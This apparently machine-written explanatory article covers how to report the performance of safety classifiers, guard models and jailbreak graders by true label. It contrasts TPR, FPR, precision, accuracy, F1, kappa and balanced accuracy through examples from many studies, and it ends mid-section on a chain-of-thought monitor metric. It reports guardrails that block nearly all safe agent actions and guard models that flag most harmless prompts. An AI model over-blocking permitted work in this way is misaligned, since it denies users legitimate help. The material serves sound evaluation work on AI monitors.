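# Reporting the performance of safety classifiers by true label

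## True labels, verdicts and the rates computed from them

A safety classifier is a program that sorts messages, AI model outputs or AI agent actions into harmful and harmless. Online platforms use these classifiers to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to screen what people ask a language model and what the model replies. Testing a classifier requires cases for which the right answer, called the true label, is already known. Reporting by true label means stating separately how often the classifier flags harmful cases and how often it flags harmless ones. Many reports instead give a single overall score, such as the percentage of correct verdicts. That score can look good even if the classifier cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

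### From a case to a verdict

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current classifier for reviewing logged conversations with AI assistants. Each case is a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply. The classifier gives the case 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. Its verdict is "flagged" if any score reaches a threshold set by the operator (0.5 by default), and "not flagged" otherwise.

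Many guard models, which label another model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, give their verdict as a word and not a score. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of guard models on Taiwanese prompts, recovers a score from the probability that the model attaches to that word. If the model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9; if it writes "safe" with probability 0.9, the score is 0.1. Scores obtained this way can leave an operator little room to adjust the threshold, which is the score at which a request is flagged. Ovalle and colleagues found that models that reason before they answer tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1. One of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught 87.3% of harmful requests when its threshold let it flag up to 10% of harmless ones, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%. Iris Content Guard fell from 88.6% to 78.6% under the same change. Error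 rates therefore describe a classifier at one threshold.

Some classifiers have a third verdict besides safe and unsafe. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends it for review if the classifier is too uncertain, and otherwise lets it through. Before counting errors, a tester has to decide whether to count the third verdict as a flag. The guard model Qwen3Guard, for example, has "controversial" as its third verdict. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, it flagged 29.3% of harmless requests when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 5.9% when it counted as safe.

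The true label comes from a separate reference judgement. At least two people independently judged each prompt that Chu and colleagues sent to human annotators, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Ovalle and colleagues labelled the assistant replies in their test set by the majority vote of three language models. A label is "true" only relative to its reference, and references can reasonably differ. Chu and colleagues note, for example, that prompts about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and in Taiwan.

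### The four counts

Suppose a classifier runs on 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A confusion matrix crosses the true label with the verdict:

| True label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
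| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

A harmful case is called "positive", just as a medical test is called positive when it finds a disease. "True" or "false" indicates whether the verdict matches the label. The prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1%.

Dividing the counts by their row totals, which group messages by true label, gives the true positive rate (TPR), 60/100 or 60%, and the false positive rate (FPR), 198/9,900 or 2%. Dividing by the column totals, which group messages by verdict, gives precision, 60/258 or about 23%. TPR is P(flagged | harmful) and precision is P(harmful | flagged), so they share a numerator, the 60 harmful messages that were flagged, but have different denominators.

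The 198 false alarms are likewise 2% of the harmless messages and 77% of the flagged ones. Someone who hears "2% false positives" and concludes that 98% of flags are correct has mistaken a share of the harmless messages for a share of the flagged ones.

Machine learning and medicine use different names for most of these quantities. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines the same fractions, with subjects who truly have the outcome in place of harmful cases.

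| Term | Calculation | Example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | 60/100 | 60% | recall (machine learning), sensitivity (medicine) |
| False negative rate | 40/100 | 40% | miss rate |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 198/9,900 | 2% | false alarm rate, 1 minus specificity |
| True negative rate (TNR) | 9,702/9,900 | 98% | specificity (medicine) |
| Precision | 60/258 | 23% | positive predictive value (medicine) |
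| Negative predictive value | 9,702/9,742 | 99.6% | |
| Prevalence | 100/10,000 | 1% | base rate, pre-test probability (medicine) |

The true label itself goes by "ground truth" in machine learning and "reference standard" or "gold standard" in medicine.

### Who needs which rate

The rates by true label describe what happens to a message of a given kind. A harmless message has a 2% chance of being flagged, and a harmful one has a 40% chance of getting through. Chu and colleagues track the first rate, the FPR, because in their experience of running such systems, false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that check the prompts, reasoning and answers of other AI models, includes the second, the false negative rate, because each miss exposes users to unsafe content.

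Precision matters to whoever has to act on a flag. For a reviewer working through the queue of 258 flagged messages, fewer than one in four is harmful. Medical writers also assign different measures to different uses. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* links sensitivity and specificity to technology assessment and health policy, and predictive values to decisions by clinicians and patients. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, considers sensitivity and specificity of no use to clinicians, who have a test result and want the probability of disease. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, also prefers predictive values for actual screening, though he allows that extremely high sensitivity and specificity can guide decisions about individuals.

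However, precision alone is a poor guide for comparing classifiers, partly because it ignores misses. A classifier that flags only one of the 10,000 messages, and happens to be right, has a precision of 100% but misses 99 harmful messages. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the same warning about systems that try to predict when an AI agent's actions will become risky.

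Precision also depends on the share of test cases that are unsafe. Chu and colleagues ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used guard model, on 665 prompts, of which 133 were unsafe. It missed 58 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 safe ones, which gives a TPR of 56.4% and an FPR of 2.6%. Both rates are slightly worse than those of the classifier in the running example, but Llama-Guard-3-8B had a precision of 84%, compared with 23% for the example classifier. Its precision was higher because 20% of the test prompts were unsafe, compared with 1% of the messages in the example.

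### When a classifier discriminates

A classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless cases only if its TPR differs from its FPR. If the two are equal, a flag carries no information about the true label. Suppose a classifier flags the same share *r* of 100 harmful messages and 9,900 harmless ones. It then flags 10,000*r* messages, of which 100*r* are harmful, so 1% of the flagged messages are harmful, the same as the prevalence.

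Three simple procedures fail the test. The figures for the coin are what it would give on average.

| Procedure | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Always "unsafe" | 100 | 9,900 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Fair coin | 50 | 4,950 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Running example | 60 | 198 | 60% | 2% | 23% |

A classifier that always answers "unsafe" has a perfect TPR, and one that always answers "safe" has a perfect FPR, so neither rate means much without the other. A collapsed classifier always or nearly always gives the same verdict, whatever the true label, so its TPR and FPR are about equal. A coin flip also counts as collapsed, because it flags harmful and harmless messages at the same rate.

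The difference TPR − FPR measures how far a classifier is from collapse. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) calls this difference informedness and interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than made by chance. In the running example it is 0.58. A classifier that recognised the true label 58% of the time, and flagged about 5% of the remaining cases at random, would have the same TPR and FPR. A negative difference means that the classifier flags harmless cases more readily than harmful ones. Such a classifier still discriminates between them, and reversing its verdicts would make it useful.

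A classifier can meet this definition and still be nearly useless as an alarm, for example if it flags 3% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports near-collapse in language models that grade jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around another model's safety training. The graders sort the other model's responses into four classes, and some almost never use the class for compliance. The warning sign is counts such as 180 or 330 "evasive" labels beside 0 or 9 "comply" labels. A low count could also mean that compliance was rare, so the proposed check compares graders on the same 900 responses. It raises a warning if another grader uses a class for at least 10% of the responses and the grader under test uses it at most a third as often.

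This first version of the check had a weakness, because the other grader may be the faulty one. On one set of responses, the model allam-2-7b gave 435 "comply" labels but agreed with the reference labels only 40.7% of the time, less than the 47.2% it would have scored by always choosing the most common class. The revised check excludes graders that score below this baseline. Counting verdicts is an easy way to screen for collapse, but identifying which grader is wrong requires the true labels.

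### A judge compared with human labels

The choice of denominator can cause trouble even in a careful evaluation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, propose a defence for audio-language models, which take spoken requests. They measure its effect by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model actually fulfils, and they leave that decision to a language model acting as judge. The judge is therefore a safety classifier in its own right. To test it, human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdict, the name of the model or whether the defence was on. With the human label as the true label, the counts were:

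| Human label | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 454 of the 500 responses, or 90.8%. Lin and colleagues then write that "the false negative rate is only 3/500", which is 0.6%. But a false negative rate should be calculated over the unsafe responses only, and 3 misses out of 186 unsafe responses is 1.6%. That is still low, so their point that the judge rarely misses harm still holds. The same mistake would be much more misleading in the running example, where dividing the 40 misses by all 10,000 messages gives 0.4%, although the classifier misses 40% of the messages it should catch.

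The judge erred more often on safe responses than on unsafe ones. It flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses, an FPR of about 14%. Lin and colleagues report the imbalance as 43 false positives to 3 false negatives, or roughly 14 to 1. That ratio of counts overstates the imbalance because the sample held more safe responses than unsafe ones. The false positive rate is about 8.5 times the false negative rate.

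They also found that each of the 43 responses began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. The judge seems to have flagged them because of their topic. They conclude from this that their attack success rates are upper bounds. The sample supports this conclusion, since the judge labeled 226 responses unsafe and the annotators 186. But the 14% false alarm rate is very unlikely to apply everywhere. On a spoken version of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, one defended model had an attack success rate of 0.58% according to the judge. If the judge had wrongly flagged 14% of safe responses there, the rate would have been at least about 14%. The false alarms must be concentrated in some models, conditions or sets of requests.

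Lin and colleagues also infer that the judge's bias makes the defence look less effective than it is. This would follow if the judge's TPR and FPR were the same with the defence on and off, but the table pools the two conditions, so it does not show whether they were.

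## How accuracy, agreement and F1 hide a classifier that gives one answer

The judge in *SARSteer* agreed with human annotators on 90.8% of responses overall, 98.4% of the unsafe ones and 86.3% of the safe ones. The overall figure is closer to the one for safe responses because the sample contained more of them. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the true label, always combines results on safe and unsafe cases in this way. If most of the test set has one label, a classifier that gives that label every time can therefore score very well.

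### Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates

Write N for the number of cases and P for the number of harmful ones. The correct verdicts are the true positives (TP) and the true negatives (TN), so

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = (P/N) × (TP/P) + ((N − P)/N) × (TN/(N − P)).

The four fractions on the right are the prevalence, the TPR, the share of harmless cases and the TNR. Therefore

accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × TNR.

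In the running example, accuracy is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.006 + 0.970, or 97.6%. The harmful messages contribute 0.6 percentage points of that. Accuracy would rise only to 98.0% if the classifier caught all 100 of them, and fall only to 97.0% if it caught none. A rule that answers "safe" to every message has a higher accuracy than the classifier, at 99%.

The classifier that catches 60 harmful messages therefore has lower accuracy than the rule that catches none. Compared with the always-safe rule, it gains a correct verdict for each harmful message it flags and loses one for each harmless message it flags, so it gains 60 and loses 198. It could beat the rule on accuracy only if its precision were above 50%, meaning that more than half of its flags were correct. Many useful alarms have lower precision than that, since an operator may be willing to read three or four harmless messages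 to find a harmful one.

Real data can be almost as lopsided. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. They found 7.10% of the prompts toxic, so an always-safe rule would score 92.9%. One of the tools they tested was Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. At its recommended threshold, it caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. On a set with 7.1% toxic prompts, a classifier with those two figures would have an accuracy of 93.1%, slightly better than the always-safe rule, despite missing about 97 in every 100 toxic prompts. The researchers avoided this problem by reporting precision and recall instead of accuracy.

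A report that gives accuracy can also give the score from always answering with the most common true label, which equals that label's share of the items. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives both figures for a language model that judged 54 items. On safety risk, the model agreed with the human labels 72.2% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have agreed 79.6% of the time. The model did not give the matching label to any of the 11 items that carried a risk label. The test is small, and one person wrote both the items and the labels, but without the second percentage a reader might well have thought 72.2% was a passable result.

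### F1 has the opposite weakness

F1 is a common alternative when harmful cases are rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the TPR), and Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not appear. The running example has an F1 of 120/358, or 0.34, and the always-safe rule has an F1 of 0. If 90,000 more harmless messages arrived and the classifier passed them all, its accuracy would climb to 99.8% while its F1 stayed at 0.34. F1 therefore gives no credit for passing easy harmless messages.

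F1 can be high for a classifier that labels every case unsafe, even though it flags every harmless case. Its TPR is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence of harmful cases, *b*, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). That is 0.02 when 1% of cases are harmful, 0.67 when half are, and 0.89 when 80% are.

Some safety test sets contain mostly harmful cases. The main set in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded runs by AI agents, has 400 unsafe runs and 136 safe ones, so a rule that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.85. To check that strong models had not benefited from this imbalance, *HINTBench* rescored the models on a balanced set with 136 randomly drawn unsafe runs, and repeated the draw five times. The ranking stayed largely the same. The best models, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept an average F1 above 0.82, while most guard models scored below 0.50, which is about what a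 coin flip would get.

Tuning a classifier for F1 can even make it give every case the same answer. Suppose an uninformative classifier gives every case the same score, so its operator can only choose how many cases, *c*, to flag. If *a* of the cases are harmful and *b* is the prevalence, the operator can expect *cb* true positives and an F1 of 2*cb*/(*a* + *c*). This F1 rises with *c*, so the best choice is to flag everything. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds at any prevalence above zero, and they call the behaviour undesirable because positive cases are usually rare.

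F1 can rank classifiers misleadingly even where harmful cases are rare. In the ToxicChat test, Perspective API had an F1 of 0.05 and the older open model HateBERT had 0.12. These scores cover only the prompts that people labelled after a filter had set aside many that were probably harmless. At least about 7% of the labelled prompts were toxic, but only 6.3% of HateBERT's flags were correct, so it flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the toxic ones. Flagging every prompt would have earned an F1 of at least 0.13, higher than either classifier's score.

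You also can't recover the two rates from an F1 score. On a test set where half the cases are harmful, a classifier that catches every harmful case and flags 35% of the harmless ones has an F1 of 0.85. A classifier that misses 26% of the harmful cases and flags none of the harmless ones has the same F1, though an operator would probably want only one of the two.

### Weighted F1 and Cohen's kappa

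To get weighted F1, the tester usually computes F1 once with "harmful" as the positive class and once with "harmless", then averages the two in proportion to the number of cases in each class. Weighted F1 therefore counts true negatives and has the same weakness as accuracy. In the running example, the classifier has a weighted F1 of 0.981, which is lower than the always-safe rule's 0.985.

Weighted F1 can also mean an average over several test sets, weighted by their size, so a report needs to define it. *RealGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model, reports weighted F1 for three tasks, with a mean of 84.91 out of 100, against 84.52 for the best version of Qwen3Guard. Under either definition, a gap of 0.39 points could come from fewer misses, fewer false alarms, or fewer of one and more of the other.

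Cohen's kappa takes a different approach. It asks how far the agreement between verdicts and true labels exceeds what would arise by chance if the two were unrelated but kept their totals:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the running example, 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier flags 2.58% of all messages. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.0258 + 0.99 × 0.9742 = 0.965. Observed agreement is 0.976, so kappa is about 0.33. If a classifier always gives the same answer, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is 0, whatever the prevalence.

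In the next table, the classifier's TPR stays at 60% and its FPR at 2%, and only the share of harmful cases in the test set changes.

| Harmful share | Accuracy | Accuracy of best constant answer | F1 | F1 of always "unsafe" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which recommends the average of TPR and TNR for choosing language-model judges, objects that kappa depends on prevalence, as the last column shows. It also objects that kappa was designed to measure consistency between annotators, so a correction for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. This second objection seems less convincing, because the correction is what gives a constant answer a score of zero. A more practical problem is that, when there are more than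 two labels, kappa pools them all and can be well above zero for a grader that never uses the label that matters most.

### Robot failure detectors

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text, can tell when a robot arm has broken a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". If they could, their verdicts might be used to train a filter that overrides unsafe movements. The test used simulated table-top tasks, and the true labels came from the simulator, which records every contact. Eleven models each judged 250 frames that showed a failure and 250 that did not. They also judged 276 ten-frame sequences, each labelled a failure if any of its frames showed one.

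The table gives four of the eleven models and the two constant answers. "Failures" is the TPR and "non-failures" is the TNR.

| Model | Frames: failures | Frames: non-failures | Frames: accuracy | Sequences: failures | Sequences: non-failures | Sequences: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% | 6.9% | 100% | 36.2% |
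| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% | 5.8% | 95.4% | 34.1% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% | 0% | 100% | 31.5% |
| Always "no failure" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 31.5% |
| Always "failure" | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% | 0% | 68.5% |

RoboBrain2.5-8B recognised 4 of the 250 failures in single frames and none in the sequences. Half of the single frames showed failures, so its accuracy of 50.8% was barely above the 50% it would get by never reporting a failure. If only one frame in 100 showed a failure, as might happen with a robot that usually works, the model's accuracy would be 99%.

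Even on a balanced test set, similar overall scores can still hide opposite errors. Qwen3-VL-32B and RoboBrain2.0-32B score within four points of each other on single frames, but Qwen3-VL-32B misses two thirds of the failures, while RoboBrain2.0-32B flags almost two thirds of the harmless frames. RoboBrain2.0-32B showed the opposite tendency on sequences, which pose the question in a slightly different form. There it flagged only 5.8% of failures and 4.6% of non-failures.

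A classifier can also have low accuracy on the sequences without having collapsed to one answer. RoboBrain2.5-8B never reported a failure there and was right 31.5% of the time, so 68.5% of the sequences must have been failures. A rule that always answered "failure" would therefore have had higher accuracy than all eleven models. But Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, with an accuracy of 54.7%, flagged 37.6% of the failures and only 8% of the non-failures, so its flags help distinguish the two, which the rule's flags cannot do.

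Tabbara and colleagues mark a result as biased if a model is right on at least 95% of one class and at most 10% of the other. This identifies models that almost always give the same answer, but not a model that answers at random, which would be right on about 50% of each class. They conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough to define failure for a safety filter, since even the best one missed 44% of the failures in single frames. Perception may be part of the difficulty, since most of the models were right less than half the time when asked which object the gripper was holding.

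### A grader that never used one label

*The Missing Compliance Class* reports a case where both agreement and kappa look acceptable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was asked to sort 900 responses from another model into refusals, evasive answers, compliance and gibberish. It never used the "comply" label, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.45. The reference judge is also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose label for each response is the majority of three judgments, so its labels are a point of comparison rather than the truth.

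The published label counts make it possible to work out, within a few responses, how the grader did on each reference label.

| Reference label | Responses | Same label from Llama-3.1-8B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 644 | 631 to 634 | 98% |
| Evasive | 121 | 68 to 71 | 56% to 59% |
| Comply | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| Gibberish | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Refusals make up 71.6% of the responses, so a grader that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with the reference judge that often. Llama-3.1-8B agreed on only 58 more responses, gaining about 70 on the evasive answers and losing about 12 on the refusals. It labelled 96 of the 128 compliant responses as evasive and the other 32 as refusals. Using it to measure how often the other model complied would have given 0%, while the reference judge found 14.2%.

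The true figure may be higher. Human annotators rated a sample of 89 of these responses. Scaled up to the full set, their ratings give a compliance rate of 28.2% (95% interval 18.8% to 40.8%), compared with 14.9% for the reference judge on the same sample. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the humans followed somewhat different guidelines, but they suggest that the reference judge also undercounts compliance, though by much less than the small grader does.

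Ranking the small graders by agreement was also misleading. Gemma-2-9b-it agreed with the reference 73.7% of the time, less often than Llama-3.1-8B, but it did identify 5 of the 128 compliant responses.

### What label counts can and cannot show

As a remedy, *The Missing Compliance Class* proposes printing how often a grader assigned each label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts are 720 "refuse", 180 "evasive", 0 "comply" and 0 "gibberish". The zero for "comply" is an obvious reason to read some of the evasive answers by hand.

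Under the final version of the rule that compares graders on the same responses, a grader gets a warning if it assigns a label at most a third as often as the grader that assigns it second most. Here the two highest counts for "comply" are 179 and 164, so the limit is about 55, a third of 164. Llama-3.1-8B (0), Gemma-2-9b-it (8) and Qwen3-8B (51) all get a warning.

The rule uses the second-heaviest user of a label because a collapsed grader inflates some other label and may become its heaviest user. Gemma-2-9b-it called 334 responses evasive, and a third of that is 111. Claude Opus 5, which showed no sign of collapse, used the label 114 times, so if the rule had used the heaviest user, Claude Opus 5 would have avoided a false warning by only three responses.

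The counts are only the column totals of a confusion matrix, so they cannot show whether a grader gave a label to the right cases. A program that flagged 258 messages of the running example at random would produce the same counts as the classifier but catch, on average, between two and three of the 100 harmful ones. Llama-3.3-70B is a less extreme case from the study. It used "comply" 67 times and got no warning, but it correctly labelled only 60 of the 128 compliant responses.

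The rule also gives no warning if most of the other graders share the fault. It requires the comparison grader to have used the label for at least 10% of the responses, so it does not apply to rare labels. On another set of 900 responses, no grader used "comply" more than 77 times, so the rule could not report that Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed, recognising only 2 of the 41 compliant responses. At the 1% prevalence of the running example, an accurate classifier would flag too few messages to activate the rule.

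### A guardrail that blocked almost everything

A classifier can also collapse towards "unsafe". *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as running a command or deleting a file, before the agent carries it out. Yang compared it with other safeguards on 630 proposed actions. The correct verdict was "allow" for 188 of them, "warn" for 98 and "block" for 344. The FPR below is the share of the 188 safe actions that got any verdict other than "allow". The miss rate is the share of the 344 dangerous actions that a safeguard let through, with or without a warning.

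| Safeguard | Accuracy | FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 text patterns | 37.9% | 0% | 85.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Always "block" | 54.6% | 100% | 0% |

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications. In this set-up it blocked every unsafe action, but it allowed only 3 of the 188 safe ones. Its accuracy was higher than that of a rule that always blocks only because of those three actions.

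This guardrail looks better than the list of text patterns by accuracy, 55.1% to 37.9%. The gap is wider for F1, which is 0.79 for the guardrail and 0.26 for the list when counting only the actions labelled "allow" or "block". However, the list has the higher TPR − FPR, at 0.15 compared with 0.02 for the guardrail. The list catches few dangerous actions, but all of its alarms on these cases are correct.

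The guardrail's accuracy also depended heavily on the mix of cases. On a second set of 300 actions, it again flagged every unsafe action, but it also flagged 96.2% of the safe ones, and its accuracy was 44.7%. "Block" was the right answer for 43% of that set, compared with 55% of the larger one.

Yang says the false alarms occur because the toolkit's check was designed to moderate chatbots rather than agent actions, and not because of tuning. But Yang also wrote a custom prompt to adapt the check, and the same underlying model had an FPR of only 3.2% without the toolkit. The result therefore applies to this adaptation and may not hold for the toolkit in general. The AgentTrust figures also need a caveat, because Yang added rules after seeing which of the 630 actions the earlier rules had missed.

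In the two AgentTrust rows, adding DeepSeek-V3 as a second opinion cut the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised the FPR by less than three points, but accuracy fell by about five points. The set has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones, so the fall cannot be explained, as Yang explains it, by safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones. Accuracy fell by the equivalent of about 31 actions, and the extra false alarms account for only 5 of them. The second opinion could only make a verdict stricter, so it cannot have undone any correct "block". At least 26 of the new errors must therefore be among the 98 actions labelled "warn", which neither the FPR nor the miss rate includes.

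## What balanced accuracy and the product of the two rates show and hide

NeMo Guardrails blocked almost everything in Yang's comparison. Its accuracy was 55.1% on one test set and 44.7% on the other, but its balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of TPR and TNR, was almost the same on both, at 0.51 and 0.52.

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Youden's index, a measure from medicine, uses the same two rates:

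Youden's index = TPR + TNR − 1.

Since TNR is 1 minus FPR, Youden's index equals TPR − FPR, which Powers calls informedness. The classifier in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.79 and a Youden's index of 0.58. Neither formula includes prevalence, so both scores stay the same if harmful messages become rarer but the two rates don't change. Balanced accuracy is also the accuracy the classifier would have if half the messages were harmful.

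For a collapsed classifier, TPR equals FPR, so TPR and TNR add up to 1. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its Youden's index is 0, whether it always answers "safe", always answers "unsafe" or answers at random.

With more than two labels, balanced accuracy is the share of correct verdicts for each label, averaged over the labels. Llama-3.1-8B, the grader that never used the label "comply", agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of responses, but its balanced accuracy over the four labels is only about 39%. Giving every response the same label would score 25%. Balanced accuracy also has a weakness here, because only 7 responses were gibberish and each of them counts as much as 92 refusals.

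### Two classifiers with the same average

The average does not distinguish a classifier that misses a lot from one that raises many false alarms. For example, a second classifier with the two rates swapped would have the same average on the 10,000 messages of the running example.

| | Running example | Rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 98% |
| TNR | 98% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 |
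| Harmful messages missed | 40 | 2 |
| False alarms | 198 | 3,960 |
| Precision | 23% | 2.4% |

The second classifier catches 38 more harmful messages than the first and raises 3,762 more false alarms, which is 99 for each extra catch. The two classifiers have the same balanced accuracy because there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one and the formula gives the two groups equal weight. Under plain accuracy, each extra catch offsets only one extra false alarm. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of each kind of error. A team that can review 300 messages a day could work with the first classifier, but the second would send it 4,058. If a missed message could lead to a death, the operator might still prefer the second.

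An operator who sets the threshold to maximise Youden's index accepts the same exchange rate, perhaps without noticing.

### Averages over categories

Reports often average a score over categories of harm or over several test sets. If a classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in nine categories and 0.50 in the tenth, its average is 0.86. A classifier that scores 0.86 in every category has the same average, but only the first does no better than chance on one type of harm. Pooling all the cases before computing the rates can hide this failure even more if the tenth category is small.

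In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples built from some 150 safety policies. For each rule, they generated examples that break it and then rewrote these into safe examples on the same topic, so both a TPR and an FPR can be computed for each category. The next table covers the examples based on Texas Bar guidance about the misuse of AI in legal work. The published averages imply 40 unsafe and 40 safe examples in six categories, and 10 of each in the third category.

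| Guard model | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | F1 | TPR, third category | FPR, third category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 85% | 2.5% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 70% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 65% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 40% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 92.5% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 80% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

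LLM Guard's overall results look fairly good because it caught every unsafe example in three of the six categories and raised no false alarms, but it caught none of the 10 unsafe examples in the third category. Ten of the other 18 guard models also caught none of them. At least some of these examples can be recognised, since Granite Guardian (3B) caught 7 of the 10 without flagging any of their safe counterparts.

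ShieldGemma (2B) and OpenAI's TextMod API flagged nothing in any category of the seven law test sets. ShieldGemma (2B) caught 40% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples, so an average over domains would hide its failure to flag any of the legal misuse. Forged filings and fabricated evidence may lie outside the harms these tools were built to find, but an operator in a law firm would still need to know that the tools miss them.

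LlamaGuard 2 has the opposite fault. It flagged between 87.5% and 100% of the safe examples in each of the seven sets, though it also had the highest TPR of all 19 models in the law domain, at 86.6%. The study's main results give F1 and TPR for each domain, and the FPRs are in an appendix. LlamaGuard 2's F1 in law is 0.62, slightly below MDJudge 2's 0.66, although MDJudge 2 caught about half of the unsafe examples and flagged at most 1.7% of the safe ones in any set.

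The same tables cast doubt on the study's finding that smaller guard models are not always worse. As evidence, Kang and colleagues cite the average F1 of LlamaGuard 3 (1B), which was 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the larger LlamaGuard 3 (8B). But the 1B model barely distinguishes unsafe examples from safe ones. On the set based on the rules of the social network X, it flagged 44.3% of the unsafe examples and 45.2% of the safe ones. Flagging 45% of a balanced test set at random gives an F1 of 0.47, about what this model got in most domains.

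The 8B model flagged 53.5% of unsafe examples and 7.3% of safe ones on the X set, so it clearly works there. On the Texas set it flagged 62.5% of unsafe examples and 82.5% of safe ones, which is worse than guessing. The average F1 therefore ranks a model that guesses above one that is useful in one domain and misleading in another.

### A test set with only one label

Some safety test sets contain only harmful requests. The TNR is then 0 divided by 0, so balanced accuracy and Youden's index are undefined. Accuracy is still defined but equals the TPR, so a classifier that always answers "unsafe" gets 100%. If a program averages over only the labels present, or fills in 1 for the missing TNR, this classifier also gets a perfect balanced accuracy. Such a test set can measure the TPR, but it can't show whether the classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

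The same problem can affect a single category within a larger test. If a tester sorts harmful messages by type but keeps the harmless ones in one pool, each category has its own TPR but they all share one FPR. A guard model that flags every mention of a drug would look excellent on drug offences, and its false alarms about medicines would be hard to see in an FPR that also covers harmless messages on other topics.

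### OpenAI's product of the two rates

OpenAI researchers proposed multiplying the two rates in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They were studying monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before answering. Their measure is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, hence its name:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

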